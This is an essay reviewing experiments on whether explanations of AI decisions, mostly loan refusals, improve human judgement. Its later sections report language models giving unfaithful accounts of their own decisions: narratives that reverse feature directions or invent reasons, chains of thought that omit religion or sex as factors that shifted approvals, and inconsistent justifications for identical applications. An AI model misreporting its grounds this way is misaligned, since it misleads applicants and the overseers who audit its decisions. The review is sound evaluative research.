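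The evidence that counterfactuals work better than the other styles is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Before seeing any explanation, people in the counterfactual group made the fewest correct decisions, and they ended level with the people who saw rules, so they may have gained more partly because they had more room to improve. Also, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't mean that the two gains differ. The gains from counterfactuals and weights differ by 0.11 correct decisions, with a standard error of about 0.15, and the gains from counterfactuals and rules differ by 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.16. Neither difference would be significant.

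No group decided twice without an explanation, so some of the gain in every group could have come from having a second chance. Being asked again may lead people to notice something they had missed or to suspect that their first answer was wrong, and either could change their decisions. The other two styles provide a partial check, because participants who saw them also had a second chance and gained less.

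#### An impossible pair of averages

Most of the gain from counterfactuals came from the 31 people who believed the AI was 63% accurate. Their average rose from 2.39 to 2.84 correct decisions, a net gain of 14 across the group. The 27 people who believed it was 96% accurate had a net gain of four. Chae and colleagues suggest that people examine explanations more critically when they think a model is less reliable. However, the published figures for the 31 people cannot all be correct.

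After the explanation, these people reportedly agreed with the AI on an average of 3.48 of the four cases. Only two of the predictions were right, so they must have accepted at least 1.48 of the two wrong ones and rejected at most 0.52. Even if they followed both right predictions every time, they could have averaged no more than 2 + 0.52 = 2.52 correct decisions, but Chae and colleagues report 2.84.

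If the agreement figure is accurate, the gain in this group was at most 0.13 instead of 0.45, and the main finding largely disappears. If the agreement figure is wrong, the gain may be real. Someone with the original responses could quickly check which is the case. Until then, the experiment is weak support for counterfactuals.

What counted as a correct decision is also open to question, because the model predicted the outcome of the institution's application process, not whether the borrower would repay. The original records lacked some of the facts a lender would want, so Chae and colleagues added made-up values for income, employment, credit score and age. They generated half of these values at random, independently of the outcome. A participant who reasoned sensibly from a credit score could therefore be relying on a number unrelated to the right answer.

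### What explanations add to the prediction

An explanation almost always comes with a prediction, and the prediction alone may account for most of the benefit. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two by revealing them in stages. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines of reasoning from a language model. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at every stage.

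| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction made the students more accurate but no more confident. Adding the explanation raised only their confidence, so a person who asked the students how sure they felt would have concluded that the explanations had helped.

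Cohen and colleagues also checked whether explanations had helped when the AI was wrong but done harm when it was right, which could leave the average unchanged. They looked at 206 puzzles where a student's first answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were correct 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but there was no sign of one. The students also had an extra chance to correct themselves at the last stage, so the design, if anything, favored the explanations.

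In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of help. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Also showing them a heat map, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities for each possible answer made no significant difference. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles.

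Experiments on practical decisions and tables of data had results similar to those of the puzzle experiments. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy and people who also saw an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how often people followed the predictions but not how often they decided correctly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants valued explanations of advice about shift plans, but the explanations didn't change how much of the advice they accepted or make them more confident in their decisions.

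Eye tracking in the nurse-scheduling study suggests one reason why explanations add so little. When an explanation was on the screen, participants looked more at it and less at the shift plan they had to judge. The explanation seems to have replaced their own checking rather than helped with it. If the same happens with loans, an officer who studies a bar chart of feature weights may learn more about the model but overlook details about the applicant.

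Explanations do sometimes help, though. In their third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI itself. The students who saw explanations followed more of the AI's right answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

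Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped with the logic questions because both were verbal, whereas a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle has to be translated back into shapes. They caution that the experiments also used different AI models and different explanations. Fok and Weld's argument about verification offers another reason. A careful reader can find the faulty step in an argument about a logic question because the question contains everything needed to check it, which is not true of a loan application.

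## Explanations written in sentences by language models

A language model wrote the explanations that helped students with the law-school questions. A lender could use one to explain refusals too, and the result would look like a deductive explanation, with reasons and a conclusion. The loan applicant with a steady income, a past default and high debt might receive this made-up paragraph:

> We could not approve your loan because your income does not provide enough security for further borrowing. Repayments of this size would leave you with too little margin if your costs rose.

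The explanation does not give this model's grounds for refusing her, though it reads well and a lender could sensibly refuse somebody on the grounds it gives. Her steady income counted in her favour (+1/6), and the model would have refused her even without it. The model records only whether an income is steady, so earning more could not change its decision. If she spends a year working for a promotion and applies again with the same default and debt, the model will refuse her again.

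A language model's written explanation supports a conclusion about the model that made the decision only if it reports what that model used, and the wording does not show whether it does. If a separate model made the decision and the language model only put its feature weights into prose, anyone who has the weights can compare the text with them. If the language model made the decision itself, there is no list of feature weights to check against, and testing its stated reasons takes experiments.

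### Putting feature weights into prose

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) follows the usual procedure. A program computes SHAP values for a prediction and picks the three largest in absolute value. It puts them in a prompt with the person's details, the predicted probability, averages for people who got a favourable decision, and instructions for the text. The language model then writes an explanation of up to 250 words.

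They tested five language models on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, which covered credit, employment, school results and law-school admission. They used another language model to extract the claims in each text, then compared the claims with the figures in the prompt.

| Language model | Feature values right | Direction of influence right | Direction right, credit data only |
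|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 60.5% |

All five models copied the facts fairly reliably. The weaker ones often misstated whether a fact had counted for or against the person, and in 86% of these errors, as in the made-up paragraph, the model gave a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a drawback, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. Since each text covers three features, the figures imply that between about 1% and 4% of Sonnet's texts, and between 29% and 86% of GPT-4o mini's, gave the wrong direction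 for at least one feature.

For a third of the students, all three of the largest weights pointed towards passing, even though the model had marked the student as at risk. Two of the language models made up difficulties, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Because the language models are prompted for reasons for an unfavourable decision, a weaker one will supply some even when the weights contain none.

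The errors were also more common for women than for men. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. That level of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%). The model gave the right direction for the most important feature for 70% of the men and only 37% of the women.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a case similar to the made-up refusal. An applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and a credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. A small language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture raised the risk, though the weights indicated that all three lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, which had nearly three times the weight of any other factor. Pratama and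 Tseng audited only this case, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

They propose three automatic checks. The text must mention only features supplied to the language model, give the right direction for each, and include the feature with the largest weight. If a text fails, the lender can send standard wording instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also tells the language model what to correct.

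At best, these checks ensure that a text is as informative as the weights it is based on. The applicant would learn from a correct paragraph that her default and her debt counted equally against her, but neither the paragraph nor the weights would show whether paying off the debt would be enough for approval.

### When the language model makes the decision

Many language models generate a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these passages mention what changes the models' decisions. They gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. They looked for factors that shifted approvals in one direction but were cited as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the model's decision changed.

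In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would satisfy a loan officer who saw only that one, but if the ratio had been enough for a refusal, the model would have refused both. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing sex as a reason.

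A language model wrote the variations, so some pairs may have differed in ways other than the intended one. The shifts are also small, so it is unclear whether the stated reasons are accurate for most applicants.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested that with a form of counterfactual simulation, using 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

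gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a gain of one-third, because it adds 10 of the 30 percentage points that were possible. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained information about how the models produced their answers. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

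Most of the gain didn't depend on a model's inside knowledge of its own decisions. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are two of the families) that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. This difference supports their conclusion that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. However, about nine-tenths of the gain remained, which suggests that written explanations are informative largely because models tend to decide on plausible grounds. If so, they will be least informative when a model decides on strange grounds.

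The two sets of results are compatible. A factor that changes four decisions in a hundred hardly affects an average score, but it determines the outcome for those four applicants, and the explanations of those decisions will usually omit it.

Other evidence is also mixed. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial data and reported the direction in which each feature had pushed their answers. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, the reports matched the measured direction 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, and 57.2% when it also had to give reasons. The paper suggests that the models relied on what the features' names imply, which could also produce the plausible falsehoods about credit. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the question without mentioning it. It also cites findings that reasoning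 tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A logic question may require written steps, but a model can probably decide on a short loan application without them.

A single explanation is hard to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give a different answer and a different explanation when asked the same question again.

### Persuasive explanations of income and school results

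*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* gave GPT-4o a description of a person and told it to state its prediction first and then explain it. The explanations were not derived from feature weights. Because the prediction came first, it can't have depended on the explanation, which is a justification that may or may not match whatever produced the prediction.

In one task, participants judged whether somebody earned more than $108,000 a year, and in the other, whether a student would pass a class. For each task, one group saw the prediction alone and another also saw a neutral explanation. The other two groups saw explanations that the researchers had requested in "a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The propaganda version for a 28-year-old executive described her as wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph". Each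 of the eight groups had 40 people, and each person judged 20 cases, for 6,400 decisions in total. Participants learned the right answer after every case. GPT-4o was right on roughly 67% to 76% of the pool of cases the researchers chose from.

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but it did affect how often people agreed with the prediction (p = 0.03). Agreement was highest with neutral explanations, the only kind that differed significantly from showing the prediction alone. The researchers had expected agreement to keep rising with persuasiveness, but it tapered off with propaganda, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

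An unplanned analysis suggests why more agreement didn't improve decisions. Much of the increase was in cases where GPT-4o was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment saw highlights or examples, so the experiment can't show whether sentences are worse in this respect than other explanations.

### Chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

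*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Each person judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. It had learned to write from real radiology reports, so its explanations described the location and signs of a finding much as a radiologist would.

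Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People liked text best, but when the AI was wrong, those given only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both.

| Explanation | Average preference rank (1 = best) | Average seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 39.6 |
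| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Both | 2.05 | 43.1 |

All the suggestions came from the same classifier, but participants believed they were using four different AI systems. They estimated the one with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text.

Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. This is separate from whether the diagnosis is right, and also from fidelity, because an explanation can describe an X-ray correctly without reflecting what the network used. A poor explanation could help people notice that a suggestion was wrong, but it could also lead them to reject a right one. When the suggestion was right and the explanation poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points higher than with text and heat maps together. People seem to have accepted the AI's suggestion more readily when it came with sentences, even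 bad ones.

Explanations were most harmful when they were good but the suggestion was wrong. When radiologists had rated the explanation of a wrong suggestion fairly highly, people who saw it as text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than people who saw no explanation. True statements about an X-ray can support a false diagnosis, just as a real default and real debt can support refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it.

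Combining text with a heat map worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. Accuracy in those cases was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. (The paper gives the improvement over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.) This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though some of the study's other effects did not. But a hospital can't select those cases in advance, because it would have to know which suggestions were wrong.

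### Whether people read the text, and what it contains

A written explanation can help only if people read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Some also saw feature weights, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those with highlights took 1.9 times as long on the second decision, those with a bar chart 3.2 times and those with text 4.0 times. The highlights were tested in an earlier round with a simulated AI, so the comparison between formats is imperfect.

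To test attention, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. They had little reason to read closely, since the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people read an explanation closely only when they expect to learn something from it.

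The content of a written explanation also matters. Cohen and colleagues gave another group of students explanations by human experts for the law-school questions. These students were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who saw the language model's explanations, so putting reasons into sentences was not enough by itself to produce the higher accuracy.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a passage. They were right 50.2% of the time without explanations and between 51.2% and 55.2% with five ordinary kinds of explanation. With explanations from a language model trained using data on people's actual decisions, they were right 63.8% of the time. Accuracy was only 55.2% when the training used a language model's decisions instead. Training with data on people's decisions can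 therefore make written explanations more helpful to readers. But it adjusts the explanations to their effect on those decisions, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate accounts of how the model decided.

### Conditions, exceptions and checkable facts

The best argument for text is that it can express "unless" and "only if", which a heat map cannot. The loan applicant could receive this instead of the paragraph about her income:

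> The model rejected your application because you have both a past default and high debt. With your steady income, either a clean record or low debt would have been enough for approval. Without a steady income, you would have needed both.

If she assumes that a better answer never hurts an applicant, she can work out the model's decision for all eight profiles from these three sentences. The similar refusals, the weights and the rule each left some of these decisions undetermined. Mayne and colleagues similarly argue that language can describe non-linear relationships which the additive weights of LIME and SHAP can't capture.

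Readers can also check a text's factual claims if they have the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people used an AI fact-checker that gave them two source documents for each claim. They decided whether to use its verdict or do more research, and rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI also gave a written explanation, they used the documents less, though they went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate. The question participants were asked may have encouraged this. The researchers chose it after a pilot in which people judged whether claims were true, and often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI.

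People may not open a source even when an answer links to it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested answers with and without explanations and clickable sources. According to the fact-checking study, people overrelied less on an earlier question-answering system when it listed its sources, but they opened those sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen good sources, so seeing a reputable name may have helped more than reading the page.

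The lender can confirm from the loan applicant's file that she defaulted, but to find out whether the default affected the model's decision, someone has to change that input and run the model again. The lender could test all three sentences of the better explanation this way before sending it. The same test would show that the paragraph about her income doesn't explain the refusal, because the model refuses her whether or not her income is steady.
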